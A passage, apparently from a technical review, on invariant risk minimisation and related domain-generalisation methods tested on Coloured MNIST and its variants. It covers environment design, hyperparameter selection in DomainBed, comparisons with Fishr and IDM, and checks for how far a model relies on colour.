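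MRI removes the fault in Kamath and colleagues' example. Among images labelled +1, the average output is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other. Whatever the label noise, these are equal only if w₂ is zero. But like matching features within each class, MRI rules out shape if one environment has more high digits than the other.

Even exact IRM can select a poor feature when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed a task with two features, each with the same relation to the label in every environment. The first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives a lower loss in the training environments, so IRM selects it, but its loss rises elsewhere towards 0.5, the loss from always outputting 0. It therefore helps to check how much a model's loss varies between environments, as well as the penalty.

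### Does the relation between input and label change?

If the label depends on the whole input in the same way everywhere, ERM already has the right target. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* using the original Coloured MNIST and three new variants. They call the original anti-causal because colour is an effect of the label. In all four datasets, the parameters that control colour are 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test.

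- **Covariate shift.** Labels have no noise, and each image first gets a random colour. The builder then keeps an image with probability 1 − ψ if its colour matches its label and with probability ψ if not, where ψ is the environment's parameter. Colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of training images and 10% of test images, but shape always determines the label.
- **Confounded.** Labels have the usual 25% noise. Colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself, and the environment's parameter sets how often the colour is wrong about this.
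- **Hybrid.** Each image follows the original rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.

The table converts their test errors into accuracies, in per cent, for three training-set sizes.

| Variant | Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 52.7 | 84.2 | 91.9 |
| | IRM | 57.2 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| Anti-causal (original) | ERM | 22.0 | 25.3 | 28.0 |
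| | IRM | 22.9 | 39.6 | 67.2 |
| Confounded | ERM | 34.8 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| | IRM | 34.4 | 40.7 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid | ERM | 34.6 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| | IRM | 33.0 | 48.5 | 67.2 |

Under covariate shift, ERM's accuracy rose above 90% with more data, and neither method was consistently better. In the other three variants, ERM stayed below 50% at every size, while IRM improved with more data. The comparison isn't quite even, because ERM ran for about 118,000 steps and IRM for 1,000, so ERM had far more opportunity to memorise false labels.

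Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding is harder to overcome, since IRM barely beat guessing on the confounded dataset. A simpler explanation is that a network has to learn how colour and digit combine, because what a colour implies in that dataset depends on the digit. The dataset is the original with red and green swapped on the high digits, so the two contain the same information and an ideal learner would score equally well on both.

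Their theory concerns sample complexity, the number of examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Let |H| be the number of candidate models, L a bound on the loss, L′ a bound on its gradient and δ the allowed probability of failure. To get within ν of the lowest possible loss, ERM needs about

(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ) examples.

Under covariate shift, IRM needs the larger of

(8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ),

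where ε is the amount by which the penalty may exceed zero. The second quantity does not grow with |H|. For a large set of models, the two methods' requirements therefore differ only by the constant (8L²/ν²) · log 2.

With confounding or anti-causal features, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious feature, however much data it has. IRM gets within about √ε of the right weights with about (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ) examples. This result covers linear and polynomial models and requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p. It does not cover a neural network with two environments, although the experiments fit the same pattern. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the proof for linear models, without changing the conclusions.

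Whether invariant training helps depends on the size of ERM's bias as well as the type of shift. In a confounded regression task with ten inputs, the squared error in the weights with 50 examples was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both, because confounding biased ERM very little in that task.

A practical check is whether competent annotators would give the same input the same label in every environment. If they would, as with most photographs, the data is closer to covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues offer this as one reason IRM has shown no advantage on many benchmarks of human-labelled images.

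### Do the environments change the right things?

IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal across environments only for values of the representation that occur in more than one environment. If one environment contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches, their representations may have no values in common, and the requirement then has no effect.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CMNIST+, a dataset designed around this weakness. It has three colours and 25% label noise. In training, an image has its usual colour with probability ρ and each of the other two colours with probability (1 − ρ)/2.

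| Environment | Share with label 1 | Usual colour for label 1 | Usual colour for label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | Green | Red |
| Training 2 | 10% | Blue | Red |
| Test | 50% | Red (80%) | Green or blue (80%) |

A model can predict the environment from the colour, and then the label from the environment. At ρ = 0.9 this rule is right for 88% of training images and 35% of test images. Guo and colleagues use the term "strong triangle spuriousness" for cases where the links among colour, environment and label are stronger than the link between shape and label. In CMNIST+ this happens when ρ is above about 0.75.

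They also proposed a fix, which penalises differences between environments in the feature distribution within each class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. It uses the adversarial version of the penalty, which trains a second network to guess the environment from the features. EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning) ignores the supplied environments and infers its own.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
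|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching within classes | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| EIIL | 43.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

IRM still beat ERM by more than 20 points, but at ρ = 0.9 it did no better than chance, and the repair made no difference. Guo and colleagues chose models by their loss on held-out training data, so access to the test environment did not raise any of these scores.

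They attribute the failure to representations that do not overlap, but the dataset has a more basic problem. Red accompanies label 0 equally often in both training environments, and the association reverses only at test time. If the classes are balanced within each environment, the rule "red means 0" satisfies IRM's condition exactly. At ρ = 0.9, this rule correctly classifies 92.5% of the training images, compared with 75% for shape, so even exact IRM with unlimited data would learn it. This explains why balancing the classes did not help when Guo and colleagues tried it.

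Without balancing, shape itself violates IRM's condition. When a quarter of labels are flipped at random, no mix of digits can give more than 75% of images the label 1. Reaching 90% requires selecting images by their final label, which changes the relationship between shape and label. In the first training environment, 75% of the images whose shape indicates label 0 carry label 1.

The training environments therefore have to vary every spurious relation that might break later, while keeping the core relation fixed. For linear models with Gaussian data, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves that the invariant features can generally be identified if the environments vary every independent spurious direction, which takes at least one more environment than there are such directions. By analogy, two colours form one direction, so two environments are enough for the original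 dataset. Three colours form two directions and would need at least three environments, but CMNIST+ has only two for training.

The same paper proposes a diagnostic, the diversity score, for how much the environments differ. It uses the features from the last hidden layer of a model trained with ERM. Each feature has a correlation with the label in every environment, and the feature's range is the highest of these correlations minus the lowest. The diversity score is the median range across features.

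On a version of Coloured MNIST, this score was 0.12 when the environments' flip rates were equal and 0.45 when they differed by 0.8. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61% in the first case and 84% in the second, while ERM's was 54% and 76%, so the greater diversity helped both methods. IRM already led by seven points when the flip rates were equal, and that lead cannot come from comparing flip rates.

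### Does the method help by resisting false labels?

Such a lead may come from resistance to memorising false labels. Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that this resistance explains much of the success of IRM and V-REx on synthetic data.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with far more inputs than training examples, so it can fit every label, including false ones. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. A solution based on the core feature has to memorise the false labels. A solution based on the spurious feature has to memorise those images where the feature disagrees with the given label. If γ is the share of images where the spurious feature matches the true label and η is the label noise, the spurious solution has to memorise

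n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

more of the n images than the core solution does. With 1,000 images and γ = 0.99, the difference is 10 images when labels are clean and 5 when a quarter are wrong. The spurious solution has the smaller weights overall if its rule is simple enough to outweigh the cost of memorising these few extra images. Noise makes this more likely, and more data makes it less likely.

On the original Coloured MNIST, ERM fails even with unlimited data. In the theorem's setting, ERM fails only because the data is finite, and with enough data it would rely on the core feature.

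IRMv1's penalty can discourage memorisation. For a single image with label 1, it reverses the usual training update at low to moderate confidence, which makes it harder to push the model towards a false label. With a penalty weight of 100, the reversal covers logits from about 0.01 to 1.26. This calculation treats each image separately, whereas the actual penalty averages over an environment before squaring, so it only partly explains what happens in training.

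Qiao and Low varied the label noise in Coloured MNIST's training data and found that ERM was competitive when there was almost no noise. As noise increased, ERM's accuracy fell much faster than that of IRM and V-REx. With 25% noise and 20,000 training steps, ERM and group DRO memorised the false labels, while IRM and V-REx largely did not.

The advantage did not extend to photographs. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA into two environments each, with twice as many images from the rare groups in one as in the other. They compared worst-group accuracy with and without 10% label noise.

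| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

V-REx was the best of these three methods on both noisy datasets, and IRM was the worst. On four other image collections, whose test images came from a new source, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, did best.

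Qiao and Low offer several explanations. Their networks were pretrained, so they needed few training steps and had little time to memorise. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than colour. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Finally, the strength of the correlation differed by less than two percentage points between the two environments, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST. This small difference could also explain why IRM did not help, because IRM relies on differences between environments. The results therefore show that invariant training does not automatically help on photographs, but they do not show how well it would work on them with more varied environments.

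### Who decides what the environments are?

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. Creager and colleagues proposed EIIL, which infers environments using a reference model, usually one trained briefly with ERM. EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to each environment, and chooses these probabilities to maximise the reference model's IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model with IRM on the resulting environments.

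Suppose the reference model uses only colour. The division with the largest penalty puts all images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The colour-flip rates are then 0 and 1, a much larger gap than in the original data, while shape still matches 75% of labels in both environments. Inferred environments can therefore be better than the supplied ones.

EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. If that model used only shape, EIIL would separate the images by whether shape matched the label. Colour would then match 85% of labels in both environments, and IRM would keep colour and discard shape. This is a danger when the core feature is the easier or stronger one. EIIL also scored 7 to 15 points below IRM with the supplied environments on CMNIST+, so inferred environments are not always an improvement.

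*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) replaces this optimisation with clustering. The method trains an ordinary ERM model on Coloured MNIST and sorts the training images into eight clusters by the model's internal features. At an average flip rate of 0.15, the clusters were 99.99% pure in colour but only 85% pure in label.

Within each cluster, most images with the less common label have a colour that conflicts with that label. All images with the less common label form one environment. The other environment contains the same images plus an equal number with the more common label, so colour is nearly uninformative about the label there.

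| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM, all training images | 16.9 |
| ERM, balanced set only | 65.7 |
| IRM, supplied environments | 66.9 |
| IRM, environments from clustering | 68.0 |
| EIIL | 68.4 |
| Greyscale oracle | 72.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from balancing the data. ERM trained on the balanced set alone was only 2.3 points behind IRM with both inferred environments. The figures for EIIL and for IRM with supplied environments come from the original papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. IRM with the inferred environments had nearly constant accuracy as the test flip rate varied from 0.1 to 0.9, which is better evidence of invariance than a single score on a reversed test.

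Le and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their motivating example shows a limit of the method. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, almost half of the benign cases show a coloured patch, but none of the malignant ones do. A cluster of images with patches would contain only benign cases, with no conflicting images to find. Before using either method, a user should look at some images from each inferred environment and check which feature separates the environments.

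### Is there enough data and computation?

IRM needs enough data to distinguish real differences between environments from sampling noise. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues on the original dataset, it had no clear advantage at 1,000 or 5,000 images but led by 14 points at 10,000. Kamath and colleagues show that the exact condition is sensitive to such noise. With label noise of 0.25 and flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, linear IRM finds the shape predictor. When they changed these rates by at most 0.005, as sampling might, linear IRM output 0 for every image. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight tolerated the same change.

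*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared IRM and ERM with the greyscale oracle on its own version of Coloured MNIST, at two total training set sizes.

| Method | Accuracy, 500 images (%) | Accuracy, 2,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale oracle | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 91.0 |
| ERM | 69.0 | 90.0 |

ERM's gap to the oracle fell from 13 points to 3, and IRM's from 10 to 2. These results do not apply to the original dataset, where label noise limits a shape-based classifier to 75% accuracy. The oracle's 93% accuracy means this version has little or no label noise, so ERM does not strongly favour colour, and more data can close most of the gap without any invariance penalty. On the original dataset, ERM's accuracy was still 28% with 60,000 images.

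The paper's main result is that finding the invariant features can take too much computation even when there is enough data. The proof uses data with many inputs, where one combination of a few inputs predicts the label and a spurious input's relation to the label varies between environments. An exhaustive search can find the right combination from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast method that succeeded with the same amount of data would also solve a problem that the paper assumes is hard.

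The paper motivates this assumption with the planted-clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network, but does not derive it from that problem. The result also concerns the worst case, and Coloured MNIST does not resemble that case because it has a single obvious cue. In small synthetic tests designed to contain many misleading alternatives, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

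To find out which resource is lacking, a user can hold the dataset fixed and search harder for invariant features. If accuracy keeps improving, too little computation is probably part of the problem. If it does not and the diversity score is low, the paper advises collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more of the same kind.

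## Choosing hyperparameters and comparing methods fairly

A hyperparameter is a setting that the user fixes before training, such as the learning rate or IRM's penalty weight. Users normally train models with several settings, measure each model's accuracy on validation data (examples held out of training) and keep the best. On Coloured MNIST this routine picks the wrong model, because held-out images from the training environments have the same colour flip rates as the training images. A model that follows colour gets 85% of these held-out images right, while one that follows shape gets at most 75%. A user can therefore train an invariant model and then discard it for its low validation accuracy.

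More validation data would only make this mistake more certain. A standard test suite sets aside about 9,300 validation images, which keeps sampling error under half a percentage point, so a ten-point gap will almost never disappear by chance.

### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters. They built the DomainBed suite, which first contained seven image datasets and nine training methods, and compared three selection rules:

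- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of each training environment, pool these images and keep the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and measure accuracy on it. Keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments come from one larger population of environments.
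- **Test-domain validation.** Keep the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but they report it with limits. Each method gets 20 looks at the test environment, one per setting, and nobody may stop a run early because its test accuracy looks good.

DomainBed draws 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, new initial weights and new data splits. If they had repeated only the final training run, a method that happened to draw good settings would have looked reliably better. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

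For Coloured MNIST, DomainBed divides all 70,000 MNIST digits evenly among the three environments, without overlap, and trains a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters). Each environment serves in turn as the test environment. The table gives the 2020 test accuracies in per cent, with columns labelled by the test environment's flip rate.

| Selection rule | Method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Average |
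|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The 0.9 column is the usual benchmark, where the correlation is reversed at test time. IRM's scores of 10.1% and 65.2% come from the same random searches and differ only in how the final network was chosen. The searches therefore produced networks that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% under that rule because it selects networks that rely on colour, so these scores are almost useless for comparing the methods.

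Selecting hyperparameters on test data also raised ERM's accuracy, from 10.0% to 30.0%, even though ERM has no invariance penalty. The fair estimate of IRM's advantage is therefore 35 points (65.2% against 30.0%). Comparing IRM's best test-selected score with an ERM baseline selected on training data would inflate the advantage to 55 points.

The other two columns hardly test for shortcuts. For example, when the test flip rate is 0.1, the training environments have rates of 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. Colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, so even ERM learns shape.

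Leave-one-domain-out fails for a different reason. With two training environments, leaving one out leaves only one to train on, which is too few for a penalty that compares environments. If the remaining environment has a flip rate of 0.2 and the omitted one 0.9, a model that learned colour scores 10% on the omitted one. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule can select settings that prevent learning. This probably explains the accuracies just below 50% in the table. When the flip rates are 0.1 and 0.2, a model that learned colour in one environment also does well in the other, so the rule again selects models that use colour.

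The figures changed somewhat in the version published in 2021. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) takes most of its baselines from that version and lists averages of 57.8% for ERM and 67.7% for IRM under test-domain selection. ERM scores 28.7% in the reversed environment. If IRM still scored about 73% in the other two environments, its reversed score fell from 65.2% to roughly 57%.

### Is it legitimate to look at the test environment?

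Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain selection. They argue that when the misleading feature predicts the training labels best, validation on training environments will reject the models that a method like IRM is meant to find. Models with equal validation accuracy can also behave very differently in other environments. Ramé and colleagues also think it unrealistic that anyone would deploy a model without labelling a few new examples to check it.

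This last argument is reasonable, but DomainBed's version of the rule uses about 4,700 labelled test images, which is more than a quick check. Fifty images would distinguish a model with 10% accuracy from one with 65%, but are far too few to rank methods that differ by two or three percentage points. A user with labelled test images could also train on them, so the right baseline is ERM with the same images added to its training data.

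The number of settings evaluated on the test set also matters. Suppose a method's test accuracy is normally distributed across settings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 settings will be about 9 points above the method's average, and the best of 200 about 14 points, even if the settings differ only by luck.

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show how accurate ERM can be after a large hyperparameter search. They tried at least 200 settings for each of five optimisers and reported the best accuracy in the reversed environment, which was 34.0% with plain stochastic gradient descent, 73.9% with Adam and 89.3% with RMSProp. They suggest that Adam and RMSProp memorised the training images instead of learning colour.

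Naganuma and colleagues give their label noise as 15%, so a perfect shape model would score 85%. Reaching 89.3% requires using colour in reverse, which memorisation cannot fully explain. If the experimenter selects the best of 200 runs by test accuracy, one odd run is enough to produce such a score. At 15% noise, colour no longer predicts the training labels better than shape does, so these scores are not comparable with DomainBed's. They are still a reason not to treat a test-selected ERM score as a fixed property of ERM.

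Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two methods from earlier work for selecting models and hyperparameters without test data. One is to choose settings on a different dataset, which works only if the two datasets are alike. The other is to choose the model with the lowest training objective, including the penalty. The second method cannot be used to choose the penalty weight, because a weight of zero removes the penalty from the objective.

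Ramé and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks check calibration in the training environments, meaning whether a model is right 65% of the time when it is 65% confident. The two-bit model of shape and colour shows why this could work. When shape and colour conflict, ERM's ideal predictor is 65% confident, but it is right 57% of the time in the environment with flip rate 0.2 and 75% of the time in the other. A model that uses only shape is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both. With DomainBed's validation sets, the sampling error on the 57% and 75% figures would be little more than one percentage point each, so the difference would be easy to see.

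A model that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough to select a model. A workable rule would be to keep the most accurate model among those that are well calibrated in every training environment. This rule still needs a tolerance for calibration error. It also amounts to checking IRM's condition on held-out data, so it would fail wherever that condition fails, for instance when the environments do not vary the misleading feature.

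### Two protocols under one name

Papers report "Coloured MNIST" scores from two quite different experiments, the original IRM set-up and DomainBed.

| | IRM set-up | DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Convolutional, four layers |
| Image size | 14×14 | 28×28 |
| Images per training environment | 25,000 | About 18,700 |
| Images per step and environment | All 25,000 | 8 to 512 |
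| Training steps | 501 | 5,000 |
| Hyperparameters | One set, from 50 trials with IRM | 20 random sets per method |
| Repetitions | 10 runs with fixed settings | 3 runs, each with a new search |
| Figure after ± | Standard deviation | Standard error |
| Usual headline score | Reversed environment | Average of three environments |

Batch size is probably the most important difference for methods that compare environments. The training environments differ by ten points in how often colour predicts the label correctly. With 25,000 images from each environment, the standard error of that difference is 0.3 points. It rises to about 6 points with 64 images, the middle of DomainBed's range, and to about 18 with 8 images. The difference that a penalty relies on is therefore barely detectable in a batch of 64 and lost in the noise in a batch of 8.

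DomainBed's random hyperparameter search in 2020 could not have reproduced the original IRM configuration. It drew learning rates between about 0.00003 and 0.0003, while the original code uses 0.00049. Fewer than one trial in 100 would draw a penalty weight as high as the original 91,000.

The IRM set-up has its own source of unfairness, because later papers often reuse the hyperparameters found for IRM. This saves computation and prevents a new method from being over-tuned, but it can still skew comparisons. When Ramé and colleagues applied these settings to a version without label noise, IRM scored 82.2%, whereas Choe and colleagues had obtained 91.0% on such a version with other settings.

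### Fishr under both protocols

Fishr adds a penalty based on gradients. For each training image, it computes how the image's loss would change with each weight in the network. It then takes the variance of these gradients across the images of each environment and penalises differences between environments:

minimise average of R_e + λ · average of ‖v_e − v̄‖², both averages taken over the training environments.

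Here v_e lists the gradient variances in environment e, one per weight, and v̄ is their mean across environments.

Fishr's penalty is easiest to work out for the constant term in the last layer. The gradient of this weight for one image is the predicted probability minus the label, so when these errors average to zero, their variance is the mean squared error. A colour model with 85% confidence has a mean squared error of 0.163 in the environment with flip rate 0.2 and 0.093 in the other. A shape model with 75% confidence has 0.188 in both, so Fishr does not penalise it. For this weight, Fishr acts nearly the same as V-REx, which equalises the losses. For the other weights in the layer, Fishr counts an image's error more heavily if the corresponding feature is strongly active, so it also compares errors among images that share a feature.

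Ramé and colleagues ran it under both protocols. In the IRM set-up, they changed only the penalty. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, with Fishr applied to the last layer only. The DomainBed results use test-domain selection.

| Method | IRM set-up, reversed | DomainBed, reversed | DomainBed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| V-REx | 67.2 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| Fishr | 69.5 | 58.9 | 68.8 |

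Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns. Fishr's 68.8% does not replicate its 69.5% from the IRM set-up, because it averages two easy environments with a reversed one, where Fishr scored only 58.9%. With training-domain selection, its reversed score was 10.1%, no better than ERM's. The spreads are not comparable either, because the 69.5% is reported with a standard deviation (1.0 across ten runs) and the 58.9% with a standard error (3.7 across three runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4).

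The DomainBed result also depends on Fishr keeping a running average of the gradient variances across batches, to cope with small batch sizes. Without this average, Fishr scored 34.0% in the reversed environment, only five points above ERM. In a separate test, Ramé and colleagues gave V-REx the same kind of running average, and V-REx's score rose from 55.2% to 59.9%, slightly above Fishr's. Fishr's lead over V-REx in the table therefore seems to come from the running average on this dataset, not from the gradient variances. On images of office and household objects, the running average did not help V-REx, and Fishr stayed ahead.

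Copying baseline results from earlier papers can hide a similar inequality. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) tested IDM, which aligns both gradients and internal features across environments. In the IRM set-up, they ranked models by the lower of training and test performance and selected the highest-ranked one, which they say follows the original IRM paper. IDM scored 70.6% in the test. Their figures for ERM, IRM, V-REx and Fishr are identical to those Ramé and colleagues had published using settings tuned for IRM, so ERM, V-REx and Fishr apparently got no hyperparameter search of their own.

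### One dataset's share of an average

DomainBed papers usually summarise a method by its average over all seven datasets. Two are Coloured and Rotated MNIST, and the other five consist of photographs, in some cases mixed with drawings. The table shows each method's gain over ERM, in percentage points, under test-domain selection, calculated from the results that Dong and colleagues compiled.

| Dataset | Fishr | IDM |
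|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | +11.0 | +14.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| VLCS | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| PACS | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| OfficeHome | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| TerraIncognita | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| DomainNet | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +14.7 | +18.0 |
| Average gain | +2.1 | +2.6 |

Coloured MNIST accounts for 75% of Fishr's average gain over ERM and 79% of IDM's. Without it, both methods average 71.1%, against 70.5% for ERM, and IDM's lead over Fishr disappears. Just one of the suite's 31 test environments, the reversed one in Coloured MNIST, accounts for about two thirds of Fishr's total gain.

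IRM is a more extreme case. In the 2020 results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, its average accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's when hyperparameters were selected on test-domain data. It was 11.7 points ahead of ERM on Coloured MNIST and a total of 10.7 points behind on the other six datasets.

The selection rule also changes these shares. With training-domain selection, Fishr's total gain over ERM was 4.0 points, only 0.5 of which came from Coloured MNIST. This advantage is smaller but comes mostly from photographs and drawings, so it is better evidence for someone who works with such images.

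### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a score on Coloured MNIST or a similar dataset:

- The selection rule, next to every score. Test-selected scores need a test-selected ERM baseline beside them.
- The number of times anyone looked at test accuracy, including early stopping and informal trials while developing the method.
- The number of random seeds, and whether each repetition included a new hyperparameter search or only a new training run.
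- The spread, labelled as a standard deviation or a standard error. If some runs collapsed to chance, their number is more informative than either.
- A greyscale oracle with the same network and the same amount of data. This is different from testing a colour-trained model on grey images, which some papers also report. In the IRM set-up, ERM scored 71.0% on grey images and 14.0% on coloured ones.
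- ERM with the same number of trials, the same choice of optimisers and any technique, such as a running average, that also makes sense for it. Competing methods need the same treatment.
- The protocol, the label noise and all flip rates, with the score in the reversed environment given separately from any average.

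## Interpreting the scores

A reader can use a model's test score on Coloured MNIST to estimate how far the model relies on colour. The estimate assumes that the model recognises the digits correctly, so it needs checking against other evidence.

### From accuracy to colour use

Shape and colour point to the same label on some images and to different labels on the rest. Only the conflicting images show which of the two a model follows. Let q be the share of conflicting images on which the model sides with colour. On the original test set, a model with q = 0 scores 75% and a model with q = 1 scores 10%, so for a model that reads every digit correctly

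test accuracy (in per cent) = 75 − 65q.

In the original paper, ERM's 17.1% implies a q of about 0.89, and IRM's 66.9% implies about 0.12. ERM can rely on colour completely. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses only zeros and ones, ERM scored 90% on held-out training data and 10% in the reversed test.

The formula holds only for the original settings. More generally, for label noise η and test flip rate p, the accuracy as a fraction is (1 − η) − q(p − η). Other datasets called CMNIST may need a different formula. The one in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) has five classes and five colours, which match in 99.5% of training images and are unrelated in the test set. A model that follows colour would score about 20% on that test set, the same as guessing.

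This calculation counts misread digits as colour use. When a model that follows shape puts a digit in the wrong half, it is right 25% of the time instead of 75%. A network that ignored colour but misread 16% of the digits would therefore also score 66.9%. The greyscale oracle scored 73.0%, so misreading about 4% of digits is normal for this kind of network. Using the oracle's score in place of 75 lowers the estimate of q for IRM to 0.10, but an IRM network may well read digits less accurately than the oracle.

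Memorisation can inflate training accuracy. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is 2.4 points above the 85% ceiling for any rule based on shape and colour. With 50,000 training images, the sampling error on that ceiling is under 0.2 points, so chance can't explain the excess. Differences in handwriting can't explain it either, because the labels and colours were flipped at random, regardless of handwriting. The network must have memorised some individual images, enough to get about a sixth of the misleadingly coloured ones right.

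The excess in training accuracy disappears on new images, as expected. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) reports that ERM scored 88.6% and 79.7% on fresh images with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an average of about 84%. Held-out accuracy is therefore a better basis than training accuracy for estimating how much a model loses when the correlation reverses.

### Checking directly what a model uses

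The benchmark's builder controls both digit shape and colour, so several checks can measure a model's use of colour without relying on a single accuracy figure. The table shows the expected results for a model that reads digits correctly.

| Check | Follows colour | Follows shape | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when a digit is recoloured | 100% | 0% | 100q |
| Accuracy with random colours | 50% | 75% | 75 − 25q |
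| Accuracy where colour is right, minus accuracy where it is wrong | 100 points | 0 points | 100q |
| Label frequency at a given model output | Differs between environments | Same in all | – |

The most direct check is to recolour each image by swapping its red and green layers, then count how often the predicted label changes. This needs no labels, and both versions of the image resemble the training images. Recording the change in the logit is also useful, because some models use colour only to adjust their confidence. Removing the colour shows only whether the network has learned shape, not whether it uses shape when colour is present.

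Randomising one feature also works on photographs if the tester can separate their parts. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) fed a Waterbirds network the bird alone and the background alone. The two logits roughly summed to the logit for the full picture, so the network seems to process bird and background almost independently. The paper also trained a small network on a five-colour MNIST where colour matched the class in at least 99.5% of training images. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but retraining only the last layer on data with random colours restored strong performance. A very low score therefore shows which features the final classifier uses, but the network may still have learned the others.

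Accuracy by group can help show whether errors come from using colour or from misreading digits. In the Coloured MNIST results from Medina and colleagues, ERM averaged 33.0% and scored 25.1% on its worst group. The formula gives a q of 0.65 for that average and predicts 26.5% accuracy on images whose colour is wrong, which is close to the worst group's score. IRM averaged 65.1%, which would imply a q of 0.15, but it scored 64.6% on its worst group. With the usual test flip rate, nine tenths of the images have the wrong colour, so IRM's accuracy on the rest can't have been above about 70%. The true q is then at most 0.05, and most of IRM's shortfall comes from misreading digits.

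The last check is to plot label frequency against model output for each environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. When ERM's ideal predictor is 94% confident, its prediction matches the label 92% of the time in one training environment, 96% in the other and 25% in the test environment. Unlike the other checks, this one does not require knowing which feature is spurious, but it only reveals features whose usefulness differs between the environments plotted.

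### Testing across a range of flip rates

For a fixed model, expected accuracy plotted against the test flip rate is a straight line whose slope depends only on q. Raising the flip rate from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers expected accuracy by 80q percentage points, regardless of how many digits the model misreads. Accuracy on a single reversed test set depends on both the slope and the height of this line, and testing at several flip rates makes it possible to separate them.

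Bae and colleagues ran such a sweep, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They also introduced meta-IRM, which takes a trial training step on one environment and then adjusts the original weights so that the model does well on the other environment after that step. It also penalises differences between the resulting losses. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at three flip rates, with q calculated from the first and last.

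| Method | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6 | 79.7 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| IRMv1 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 0.06 |
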